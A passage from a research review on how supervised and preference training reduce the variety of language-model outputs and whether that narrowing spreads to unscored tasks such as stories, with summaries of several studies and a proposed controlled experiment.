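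The remedy in the paper's title separates choosing a subject from writing about it. During pretraining, the model learns to write a short list of tags, such as a topic and a location, before each passage. During SFT, it learns to write answers that fit the tags but gets almost no training on which tags to choose. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. The training examples were otherwise the same, so most of the ordinary SFT model's loss of variety must have come from learning the examples' choice of subjects.

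Springer and colleagues also cite *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) as one of the studies in which SFT and preference training reduced per-prompt diversity.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

Judges may well affect poetry directly. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the finished Tulu model write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five by each model. In separate sets of comparisons, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

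The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and never the most pleasant one. Its poem ranked first for preference once but typically ranked in the lower half. Across poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08).

The sample is small, and a poem's originality is not the same as variety among several poems, but the printed examples suggest that both changed. In one chat model's set about sleep, all five poems begin with "Softly". In a set about coffee, three of the five open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's five poems about coffee all open differently.

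If the readers in this experiment had been supplying preference data, they would have rewarded pleasant poems and given originality no advantage. A model trained on their choices would shift towards pleasant poems because a judge had scored poems, so the shift would not need to spread from another task.

### Broad training data leave the source open

The same problem affects nearly every comparison of a base model with a published chat model, because chat training usually includes creative requests. If the chat model's poems or stories are alike, the loss of variety may have spread from another task, or a judge may have caused it directly by scoring poems or stories.

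None of the studies in this section removed creative requests from the preference data and then tested creative writing or brainstorming. They also don't report how much variety the models lost on the tasks that judges scored, so we can't calculate a carry-over ratio (loss on unscored tasks divided by loss on scored tasks).

This problem affects the random-choice results less, because a judge is much less likely to have scored a hiding place than a poem. To check, researchers can search the Tulu 3 SFT collection, which Springer and colleagues trained on, for requests to pick a number, play a game or choose between equal options. If such requests are common, SFT may have taught the favourites directly. Researchers would need to search the preference pairs separately to investigate the further losses at DPO.

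## Does training for variety on some tasks restore it on others?

If the narrowing caused by a judge spreads through weights that tasks share, training a model to vary its answers on one task might also make it vary them more on others. Researchers have tried this mostly to make models more useful, not to explain narrowing, but their results are still indirect evidence. If variety taught on some tasks appears on others, those tasks must share part of whatever controls variety.

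The loss of variety from judged training data may not spread in the same way or as far. Training for varied answers changes the weights differently from training on answers a judge selected, and a model may have several shared parts that affect variety.

### Five tasks for training and a sixth for testing

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest design. The researchers tuned models on five tasks and measured variety on a sixth. They used the chat versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which are now superseded. Before this tuning, Gemma and Llama both gave 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

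For each prompt, the researchers chose a target distribution p* and trained the model to minimise this loss:

loss = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y)

Here p(y) is the model's probability for answer y, and the sum covers every answer in the target. Suppose the target gives ten numbers an equal chance, but the model gives 5 a probability of 0.73 and each of the other nine 0.03. The loss is then 3.19, and it reaches its minimum of 2.30 only when all ten probabilities are equal. For tasks without a complete list of answers, such as first names, the researchers used about 200 sample answers as the target. No judge scored answers during this tuning.

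The six tasks were to give a first name, a country, a fruit, a date, a number (such as a prime below 50) and an occupation. The table shows the entropy of the model's answers to each task after it had trained only on the other five.

| Task left out of training | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 3.20 | 5.03 | 3.24 | 5.57 |
| Countries | 1.58 | 2.59 | 1.19 | 2.73 |
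| Fruits | 1.96 | 2.82 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Dates | 1.82 | 2.71 | 1.47 | 2.81 |
| Numbers | 1.28 | 2.65 | 0.91 | 2.70 |
| Occupations | 1.59 | 3.40 | 3.21 | 4.68 |

Llama's variety rose on every task. Its effective number of countries (e raised to the entropy) went from about 3 to 15. The paper's entropy figures for Mistral are identical to Llama's, apparently by mistake, but it gives separate counts of distinct answers for each model. Mistral's count rose on every task except dates, where it stayed at about 23.

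Llama reached an entropy of 5.83 on first names when it trained on names alone. Training on the other five tasks produced 90% of the gain from this direct training for Llama, and 73% for Gemma. On countries and fruits, models that had not trained on the task remained well below those that had, though Zhang and colleagues show these gaps only in a chart. The gaps likely arise because a target list of countries also teaches the model which countries to name, which practice with dates or numbers cannot do.

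These measures count any distinct output as variety, including wrong answers, such as a number that isn't prime when the task asks for a prime. In a separate test, models tuned to pick a number from 1 to 10 gave exactly ten different answers in 1,000 tries, so the extra variety was valid at least in that test.

### What the six tasks have in common

The answers to the six tasks hardly overlap, so a shift towards particular answers cannot explain the gains. For example, practice in choosing fruits does not make a model more likely to pick any particular prime number. The models must have learned something more general, such as spreading probability over the available options.

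It seems likely that the tuned models learned to recognise requests that call for an even spread of answers. A higher temperature alone would not have had the same effect. To match the tuned models' entropy on names and numbers, the untuned models would have needed a temperature above 10, which would turn ordinary text into nonsense. But the tuned models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, hardly changed.

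The word "random" may have cued the model to vary its answers. It appears in some form in the paper's example prompts for five of the six tasks. The sixth example asks only for an occupation that starts with the letter A. Variety rose on that task too, but its other prompts may have included the word. It is unclear whether the effect would extend to an ordinary request for a story.

The researchers also tested longer answers by tuning Llama on all six tasks, then asking it for 1,000 random biographies of fictional people. The name Evelyn appeared 284 times before tuning and 11 times afterwards. The birth year 1985 fell from 764 to 211, while the number of women fell only from 966 to 762. Names have a direct counterpart among the training tasks but gender does not, so the gains may be larger where the new task resembles the old ones. The sentences describing each person's achievements also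 became more varied in wording, although none of the training tasks involved writing sentences.

### Rewarding unfamiliar text

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a second reward to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model. A small network learns to predict the language model's internal state after the next token, and its prediction error is the extra reward. The language model gets this reward only when it picks a token other than its most likely one, which happens about 20% of the time. As the network gets better at predicting a kind of passage, the reward for writing it shrinks.

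The researchers trained four models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, with each pair ranked by GPT-4's scores. They then sampled ten answers to each MT-Bench question on writing, role-play, science and the humanities. The table gives semantic diversity (SBERT), which is 1 minus the similarity they report.

| Model | UltraFeedback, SFT | UltraFeedback, ordinary RL | UltraFeedback, curiosity | MT-Bench, ordinary RL | MT-Bench, curiosity |
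|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.323 | 0.233 | 0.269 | 0.241 | 0.269 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.314 | 0.215 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.348 | 0.219 | 0.240 | 0.253 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.220 | 0.247 |

The curiosity reward raised diversity by 10% to 16% on UltraFeedback and by 8% to 12% on MT-Bench, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the relative gain carried over to the new questions. But UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so the MT-Bench questions are mainly new prompts for familiar kinds of task.

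Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the models' diversity on UltraFeedback by 25% to 37% from the SFT level. Sun and colleagues don't report the SFT models' diversity on MT-Bench, so we can't tell how much the models lost there under the ordinary method or calculate a carry-over ratio. They also applied the curiosity reward during the same training that caused the narrowing, so their results show that a developer can prevent some of the loss but don't test whether variety can be restored afterwards.

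Two of the models also wrote stories of up to 200 words from 1,817 opening sentences. The curiosity-trained versions wrote stories that varied more in wording and meaning, but the results appear only in a chart, again without an SFT baseline. The researchers describe the measure as diversity across the stories and don't say how many stories they sampled for each opening, so it may measure how much stories with different openings differ rather than per-prompt diversity.

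### Rewarding different meanings

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces Darling, a method that directly rewards variety in meaning. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier identifies which ones mean essentially the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four lighthouse stories had the same plot and the other two each had their own, the matching stories would score 2/3 each and the others 1. Darling multiplies this score by a reward model's quality score.

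The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers differ in meaning. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's count from 5.28 to 2.08, while Darling raised it slightly to 5.49. The 70-billion-parameter model's count started at 2.95 and was 2.31 after ordinary training and 4.26 after Darling.

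Darling clearly prevented narrowing, but NoveltyBench does not test whether this carries over to other tasks, because its prompts come from WildChat, as Darling's training prompts do. The researchers also trained Darling's classifier on NoveltyBench's human annotations. The study's other benchmarks have similar limits.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Was the task type in the training prompts? |
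|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Variety in meaning | Yes |
| AlpacaEval | Quality on general instructions | Yes |
| ArenaHard | Quality on creative writing and on hard maths and coding requests | Probably, since WildChat users can ask for anything |
| EQ-Bench | Quality of creative writing | Very probably |
| Competition mathematics | Accuracy and pass@k | Yes, for separate models trained on mathematics |

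EQ-Bench is the closest to an untrained task, because Li, Zhang and colleagues say they did not explicitly train on creative-writing prompts. But their appendix describes NoveltyBench as a selection of creative-writing prompts from WildChat, so their training data, a random sample of WildChat, very probably contained some. The smaller model's EQ-Bench rating rose from 636 to 905 with Darling and to 659 with ordinary training. The larger model's rating rose from 737 to 1,531 with Darling and to 1,261 with ordinary training. These ratings measure how good the writing is, not how much stories for the same prompt differ. No benchmark in the study measures variety on a kind of task that was clearly missing from training.

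Training the smaller model for varied wording brought some variety in meaning, but much less than training it for varied meaning. Its NoveltyBench count was 3.59 when the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences, compared with 2.28 under the same settings with no diversity reward and 5.49 with Darling, which rewards unusual meanings.

### Keeping the starting model's range

A developer can also try to preserve the variety a model already has. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues did this by changing the KL penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the answers the new model gives. Forward KL averages over the answers the starting model gave, so it rises sharply when the new model stops giving one of them.

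In the earlier lighthouse example, best-of-4 selection cut the joke's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001. A further tenfold cut would add 0.23 to forward KL but less than 0.001 to reverse KL. Zhang and colleagues' loss works in the same direction as forward KL, but replaces the starting model's answers with a chosen target.

Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, with an automatic checker that ran each query. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question and set aside 2,248 questions that the model usually solved. On these, they applied the new penalty, using the starting model's correct answers, and gave no reward. On the other 6,710, they gave the reward and applied no penalty. With forward KL as the penalty, the model in effect rehearses its old solutions while it learns new ones. They also tested Jensen-Shannon divergence, which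 compares both distributions with their average.

Results in the table are percentages. The training questions came from BIRD, Spider covers other databases, and the mathematics column averages results on six test sets with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Training on SQL | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
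| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Ordinary training on SQL lowered the mathematics score by 8 points, although the checker never scored a mathematics answer. With a reverse KL penalty, the score fell by 12 points, so penalizing movement away from the starting model did not protect mathematics by itself. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties kept the score near its starting level. Because the researchers computed these penalties only on SQL questions, the protection must have reached mathematics through the shared weights.

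The mathematics results don't show whether the model lost variety or skill. After ordinary training, the single-answer score on Spider held up while pass@16 fell by almost 13 points, which suggests a narrower range of answers. The researchers give no single-answer scores for the SQL-trained models on mathematics. Those models might have forgotten some mathematics, or stopped giving answers in the format the test expects. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as forgetting.

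The benefit on Spider seems to come from the penalty rather than from removing easy questions from the reward. With a very weak Jensen-Shannon penalty, pass@16 was 80.8%, about the same as after ordinary training. It rose as the penalty grew stronger. The problem may also be smaller in some models. GRPO lowered pass@16 on Spider only from 93.6% to 92.4% in a 32-billion-parameter model that already specialised in SQL.

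### Gaining variety and losing it

Deliberately taught variety probably spreads further than accidental narrowing. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every training example taught the same skill, giving an appropriate spread of answers, whether the subject was fruit or dates. A mathematics checker rewards a different answer to each problem, so narrowing spreads only through what the rewarded answers have in common, such as their layout or a habit of keeping to the first approach. Olmo 3's stories were as varied after training with mathematics rewards as before, which is weak evidence for this view.

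Other differences suggest the opposite. A model can narrow just by favouring answers it already gives, but to become more varied it has to produce good alternatives, and the gaps for countries and fruits suggest that practice on other tasks doesn't fully supply them. Judged training also often lasts much longer. Zhang and colleagues tuned their models for at most 50 steps, while reinforcement learning can run for hundreds or thousands.

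Restoring variety doesn't establish what caused the loss either. When asked for a random number, a chat model may favour 7 because preference training taught it to give decisive answers. Tuning may then teach it to treat these requests as an exception, which would make its numbers varied again but leave the decisive habit in its recommendations and stories. The novelty bonus in puzzle training may likewise have encouraged new exploration rather than undone the original change.

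The drop in mathematics after SQL training is the most relevant of these results to judges, because a checker's rewards on one subject reduced what the model could solve in another. Zhang and colleagues' results make it more plausible that such a drop could include variety. But their 90% and 73% figures describe how far taught variety spread between short random choices, not how much variety a story would lose when a judge scores only mathematics. To compare how gains and losses in variety spread, researchers could keep the same six tasks and replace the target distributions with a judge's choices.

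## Is variety being lost, or only wrong answers and old phrasing?

A drop in diversity can be an improvement. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and 8 are correct. Any two correct answers are 0.1 apart in meaning, and any pair that includes a wrong answer is 0.3 apart. The average over all 120 pairs is then about 0.25. If training raises the number of correct answers to 15, and correct answers are still 0.1 apart, the average falls by about half, to 0.125, only because the model gives fewer wrong answers.

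Removing wrong answers can also distort a carry-over ratio. If mathematics training makes a model better at following instructions, fewer failed answers will make its responses to instructions look more alike, and the ratio will count that as a loss of diversity that spread from mathematics.

### Lost mistakes and lost solutions

Six of the tasks in the Olmo 3 study have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated SBERT diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones, using prompts with at least two correct answers. This separates diversity lost by removing errors, which disappears in the correct-only figures, from real narrowing, which remains.

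They report that 83% of the diversity loss remains among correct answers on IFEval, 57% to 64% on the three mathematics sets, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The table compares these shares with those calculated from their scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Calculated share remaining | Reported share |
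|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The reported shares may average over more models, which could explain the small differences. The gap on MBPP matters more because it changes the conclusion. According to the reported share, most of the loss came from removing broken programs, but according to the finished models' scores, most of it was lost variety among correct programs (65% for the Think model). The structure of correct MBPP programs also suggests a real loss of variety. The average structural difference between them fell from 0.93 in the base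 model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 tries, while Instruct solved 98%, so the base model's correct-only score comes from at most 23 problems. Those problems were presumably the easiest and may allow less variety than the rest. If so, the base model's score is too low, and more than 10% of the narrowing is real.

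IFEval is the closest of the six to creative writing. Its checker tests only explicit constraints, such as a word limit, so correct answers can vary widely in content. Nearly all of the diversity loss on IFEval was a real loss of variety, not the removal of wrong answers. By analogy, removing failures probably explains only a small part of the loss on stories, although that part could be larger because base models can write broken or rambling stories.

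The four RL-Zero models that the developers rewarded only for mathematics or code lost 10% to 17% of the base model's diversity among correct IFEval answers, so better accuracy does not explain the drop. But the size of the drop doesn't match the loss on the scored task. RL-Zero-Math lost 8% of its correct-answer diversity on GSM8K and 11% on IFEval, while RL-Zero-Math 3.1 lost none on GSM8K and still lost 10% on IFEval. As with the news summaries, the drop may come from something the runs share other than a preference for one kind of solution.

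Varied mistakes can also be useful. Suppose 6 of 16 answers to a problem are correct. A majority vote picks the correct result if the 10 wrong answers all differ, but fails if they are all the same. On algebra, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about half the time on a single try, but voting added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the greater variety of RL-Zero-Math's correct answers. But correct answers count as votes for the same result however varied they are, so more varied wrong answers are at least as likely an explanation.

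### Counting only the good answers

Shypula and colleagues' measure, "effective semantic diversity," gives credit for answers that are both good and different from one another. They tested it on 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which describes an input and lets the model decide what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they always return the same outputs, so neither validity nor sameness depends on a judge's taste.

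The study also used 100 story prompts from WritingPrompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored the quality of each story and the overlap between pairs of stories. The models came from the Llama and Tulu families. The table compares preference-tuned models (DPO or reinforcement learning) with SFT models. Differences are in Cohen's d, which is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. Values beyond 0.8 usually count as large.

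| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity in meaning, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | – |

So preference-tuned models produced more distinct good programs, even though their good programs were less varied among themselves. Suppose an SFT model writes ten programs and four work, each doing something different. A preference-tuned model also writes ten, and nine work, but those nine do only six different things. The tuned model has more distinct working programs, six against four, even though a third of its working programs are duplicates.

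Which model produces more variety can depend on the number of samples. With 100 programs from each, the SFT model would have about 40 that work, perhaps doing 30 different things. If the tuned model can produce programs that do only six different things, drawing more samples won't raise that number. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per task, so their result applies to someone who wants a few dozen usable answers, but it doesn't show that training preserved the full range.

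For stories, the result also depends on the formula for effective diversity, which multiplies the quality scores of two stories by their dissimilarity. Suppose an SFT model's stories each score 0.4 for quality and any two have a dissimilarity of 0.8. Their effective diversity is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.128. A tuned model with a quality of 0.8 and a dissimilarity of 0.4 scores 0.256, twice as much, although its stories are only half as different. If the formula used the pair's average quality instead of the product, both models would score 0.32. Both formulas are valid, but the product gives quality more weight relative to variety.

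The larger difficulty is scoring quality, because stories can't be tested for correctness as programs can, so the threshold has to come from another judge. If that judge has the same tastes as the one used in training, it will give little weight to the stories that training removed. Readers in West and Potts's poetry experiment, for example, favoured pleasant poems. If similar readers supplied the scores, a model that wrote only pleasant poems could gain effective diversity while losing its unusual poems.

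Adjusting for quality would hardly change the comparison for the models trained only on mathematics or code, because their stories were about as good as the base model's. It could reverse the comparison for the finished Think model, whose stories were better but less varied.

### More varied words, more similar stories

On WritingPrompts, the lexical diversity (EAD) of stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while their semantic diversity (SBERT) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would conclude that training had made the stories far more varied. Shypula and colleagues also found, in a different set of models, that preference tuning raised the lexical diversity of stories but lowered their semantic diversity. It lowered both kinds of diversity in programs.

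Karouzos and colleagues interpret the pattern as varied phrasing of the same content. That is plausible, but part of the rise may not come from differences between stories. EAD pools all the word sequences in a set of answers, so repetition within a story lowers the score just as copying between stories does. If 16 stories were entirely different but each repeated its own text four times, EAD would be at most about 0.25. Base models often repeat themselves this way, and training that stops the repetition would raise lexical diversity even if the stories contained no new ideas.

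NLI diversity fell only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.12. Two stories about different people rarely imply each other, even when they follow the same plot, so the measure stays near 1 for almost any set of fiction. It would probably miss much of any real loss of variety.

SBERT comes closer to what a reader means by a different story, but it combines subject, style and tone in one number. The drop could mean that the Think model tells fewer kinds of story, or that it tells many kinds in one polished voice. Only the first would matter much to someone who wants plot ideas.

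### One method in many wordings

Mathematics problems make it easier to test whether such measures capture the variety that matters, because people can usually agree on whether two solutions use the same method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked annotators with engineering-related degrees to label 80 pairs of correct solutions. Two annotators labelled each pair and agreed on 80% of the pairs.

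Distances based on shared word pairs and on embeddings often disagreed with these labels. In one example, two solutions that both used the discriminant of a quadratic were further apart than two that used different methods but similar notation. Correct solutions also share a lot of text whatever the method, such as the restated problem and the final answer, which can hide differences in approach. Even when the researchers reworded solutions only lightly and kept the method unchanged, solutions with the same method ended up further apart than solutions with different methods.

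To work at a larger scale, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed. The existing measures could usually distinguish one approach from two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH dataset and counted the different approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions, averaged over 150 problems. Every version of the model had solved each of these problems at least 16 times, so neither fewer wrong answers nor a change in which problems were counted can explain a drop. The table includes versions that received an extra reward for variety, and a second count by a Qwen judge.

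| Training | Approaches, GPT-5.2 count | Approaches, Qwen count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| With a reward for varied wording | 1.52 | – |
| With a reward for varied approaches, scored by the Qwen judge | 1.43 | 1.66 |

Ordinary training removed 22% of the approaches in the 3-billion-parameter model and 10% in a 7-billion-parameter model. These losses are stronger evidence of real narrowing than the correct-only SBERT figures, which could also fall if a model started writing up different methods in the same way. The 3-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on harder competition problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, so a model can solve more problems while using fewer methods.

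Rewarding variety did not help preserve different approaches. The reward for varied wording increased textual diversity later in training, but 81% of that increase came from larger differences between solutions that used the same approach. When the Qwen judge rewarded varied approaches, the number of approaches it counted fell by 18% from the untrained model, while the number counted by GPT-5.2, an independent judge, fell by 38%. The model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge treated as different but GPT-5.2 grouped together.

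That result is a reason for caution about Darling, the method that rewards varied meanings, because its classifier was trained on the same benchmark used to measure its gain. The gain may well be real, but a measure unconnected to the reward would be better evidence.

The problems came from the same dataset as the training questions, so Lee and colleagues measured narrowing on the scored task, not whether it spread to other tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that four models, despite strong accuracy, each produce fewer distinct valid strategies than a reference set of human solutions contains, especially in geometry and number theory. This comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because solutions pooled from many people would probably be more varied than one model's even without any narrowing.

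### Openings and emotional arcs

Stories have structural patterns comparable to solution methods. A story about a lighthouse and one about a train may share few words and have very different embeddings, yet both may open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two such patterns, the type of opening and the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls). Both became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity.

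The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies slight, unintended preferences in the training signal. The best-of-4 example showed how quickly selection can amplify a preference, but this explanation applies only when the judge scores stories. The paper shows how a judge can narrow fiction directly, in ways that common measures miss, but gives no evidence that a judge of mathematics would also narrow fiction.

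*Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that measures of wording and embedding distance don't show which properties of a story are worth preserving. It measures theme, emotion and style instead. Springer and colleagues use one-word labels for names, locations and genres, which also let a reader see which feature has become less varied. Researchers still have to choose the features, though, and a study that tracks only names will miss a loss of variety in endings.

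The main evidence that diversity loss does not spread to unscored stories is that the RL-Zero models matched the base model on embedding-based scores. Those scores cannot rule out that mathematics rewards made the stories start or end in fewer ways. A large hidden change seems unlikely because the judged quality of the stories also barely moved, but confirming that would require counting their openings, arcs or plots.

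## What experiment would settle the question?

To settle the question, researchers need to have a judge score one kind of task, leave every other kind unscored, and measure how much the answers vary on both. Much of the setup already exists. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and varied the prompts and the reward separately. Each run used 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, general web questions (mostly about science) or chat requests, with rewards from either an automatic checker or a reward model.

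The table shows some of their results. MATH500 measures accuracy on mathematics problems. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of chat requests on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
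| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on one domain changed behaviour in others. Training on mathematics alone raised the chat score by 25.6 points, and training on chat improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were mathematical.

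Some of the gain in chat probably came from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, 25.6% of the base model's answers ran into the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with rewards from a checker. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already trained to chat, the same training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3. The score reached 29.9 when a reward model judged the answers to the same mathematics problems, so the choice of judge can affect chat even when the prompts are identical.

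These results don't measure how varied the chat answers were, because the researchers sampled only one answer to each AlpacaEval request. They sampled repeatedly only on AIME competition problems, where pass@32 rose from 33.3% to 38.9% after mathematics training and to 36.7% after chat training. To settle the question, their experiment would need several answers per request, a control for the judge and more repeated runs.

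### Two ways to choose from the same answers

Every version of the model should start from the same weights and already be able to finish an answer. One way to do this is to train the base model briefly on its own complete answers to many kinds of request, chosen at random. Using outside examples would be riskier, because Yin and colleagues found that SFT on 5,000 chat conversations cut their base model's MATH500 accuracy from 71.6% to 46.2%.

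Next, the model writes 16 solutions to each of several thousand mathematics problems, and the researchers discard unfinished ones. One copy of the model trains on the solution the judge ranks highest for each problem, while a second copy trains on one chosen at random from the same set. Both use the same problems, number of examples and training settings, so on average they differ only because of the judge's choices.

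Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) made a similar comparison for planning the next passage of a story in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*. They scored each plan by how much it helped a model predict the real passage. They trained models on equal numbers of the best, randomly chosen and worst plans, and averaged the results over three runs that differed only in their random choices. However, they measured how often the trained models produced a good plan, not how varied the models' answers were on an unrelated task.

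A version trained on the worst answers would be worth including here too. Reversing the judge this way should narrow the scored task much less, as in the lighthouse example. If stories still lost as much variety, their loss would have little to do with the narrowing of the scored task.

If the judge is a pass-or-fail checker, the experiment needs another version of the control. A model trained on correct solutions differs from one trained on random solutions partly because its training data contains fewer mistakes. Training one model on randomly chosen correct solutions and another on the correct solutions a reward model scores highest would separate the effect of correctness from the effect of a judge's preferences.

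The same control works for other training methods. For DPO, researchers can choose the preferred answer in each pair at random. For reinforcement learning, they can shuffle the rewards among the answers to each prompt, so the rewards keep the same spread but no longer depend on the answers' content.

### Strength, rounds and direction

The experiment should test several strengths of selection, because an effect caused by the judge should usually grow as the judge becomes stricter. In the lighthouse example, keeping the best of 2, 4 or 16 openings reduces the effective number of kinds from 3.33 to 2.04, 1.29 or 1.00, respectively. Best-of-16 leaves almost no diversity, so the weaker settings may be more informative.

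Repeated rounds help separate the effects of selection from those of the amount of training. In the ideal case, two rounds of best-of-4 give the same distribution of answers as one round of best-of-16, but take twice as much training. If answers on the scored task narrow equally in both cases, but stories lose more variety after the two rounds of best-of-4, then the extra training contributes to the loss. The random-choice copy should go through the same number of rounds, sampling from its own latest version each time.

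A pass-or-fail checker gives every correct solution the same score, so researchers who want to vary the strength of selection on mathematics would need a reward model or another judge that ranks correct solutions.

The experiment should also run in both directions, once scoring mathematics and measuring stories, and once scoring stories and measuring mathematics. The results could differ, partly because stories have more variety to lose. Karouzos and colleagues' study of domain shift tested each pair of domains one way only, such as from Reddit posts to news. Using news summaries as a third scored task would show whether any carry-over depends on something peculiar to mathematics.

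Researchers should decide in advance when to stop training and measure the model. In the puzzle experiments by Maniparambil and colleagues, the version with the novelty bonus did best on puzzles at step 10 but best on mathematics at step 15. Picking a checkpoint after seeing which one produced the most or least varied stories would bias the comparison.

### Unscored tasks at increasing distance

Researchers could test a model trained on judged mathematics on tasks ranging from new problems of the same kind to tasks that share almost nothing with mathematics. Song and colleagues found a loss of variety on questions the model had not yet solved, which are among the tasks closest to the training problems.

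| Test task | What to measure |
|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | Different methods among correct solutions |
| Programming | Different approaches among working programs |
| News summaries | Differences in meaning and in the facts included |
| Brainstorming | Different usable ideas |
| Stories | Differences in meaning, plus types of opening, setting and ending |
| Random choices | Entropy, calculated directly from the model's probabilities |

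The model should write at least 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts for every task except random choices. Researchers should report results for all answers and for those above a fixed quality threshold. Stories are the best main test because they are far from mathematics and their variety matters to users. With six tasks and several measures, at least one comparison would probably look like carry-over by chance, so researchers should name the main test and measure beforehand.

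The judged data also have to be free of the test tasks. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 data for copied wording and found overlap of 2% or less for nine of the 15 tasks, but between 7% and 30% for the other six. Such a search misses reworded prompts, so researchers should also label every training prompt by subject. Yin and colleagues had a language model label their chat prompts, and 13.3% concerned arts, literature or entertainment. Their chat-trained model would therefore be a poor test of whether diversity loss spreads to stories, and their mathematics-trained models would be much better.

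A smaller version of the experiment could avoid approximate diversity scores by counting known solution styles, as Li and colleagues did in their SQL study. They built a starting model that used five styles, each with a recognisable opening, and counted the styles in 32 sampled answers per question. Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty reduced most outputs to one style, while a forward KL penalty preserved more styles.

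To test carry-over, researchers could teach a model to use the same five styles equally often in mathematics and stories, then score only the mathematics. Suppose one style rises from 20% to 70% of mathematics answers and from 20% to 36% of stories, with the other four sharing the rest equally. The effective number of styles would fall from 5 to 1.95 in mathematics and from 5 to 4.31 in stories. Real counts would be as easy to interpret as these invented ones. But deliberately shared styles may spread more easily than natural variety, so this version could show that carry-over is possible without showing how large it usually is.

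### The central comparison in numbers

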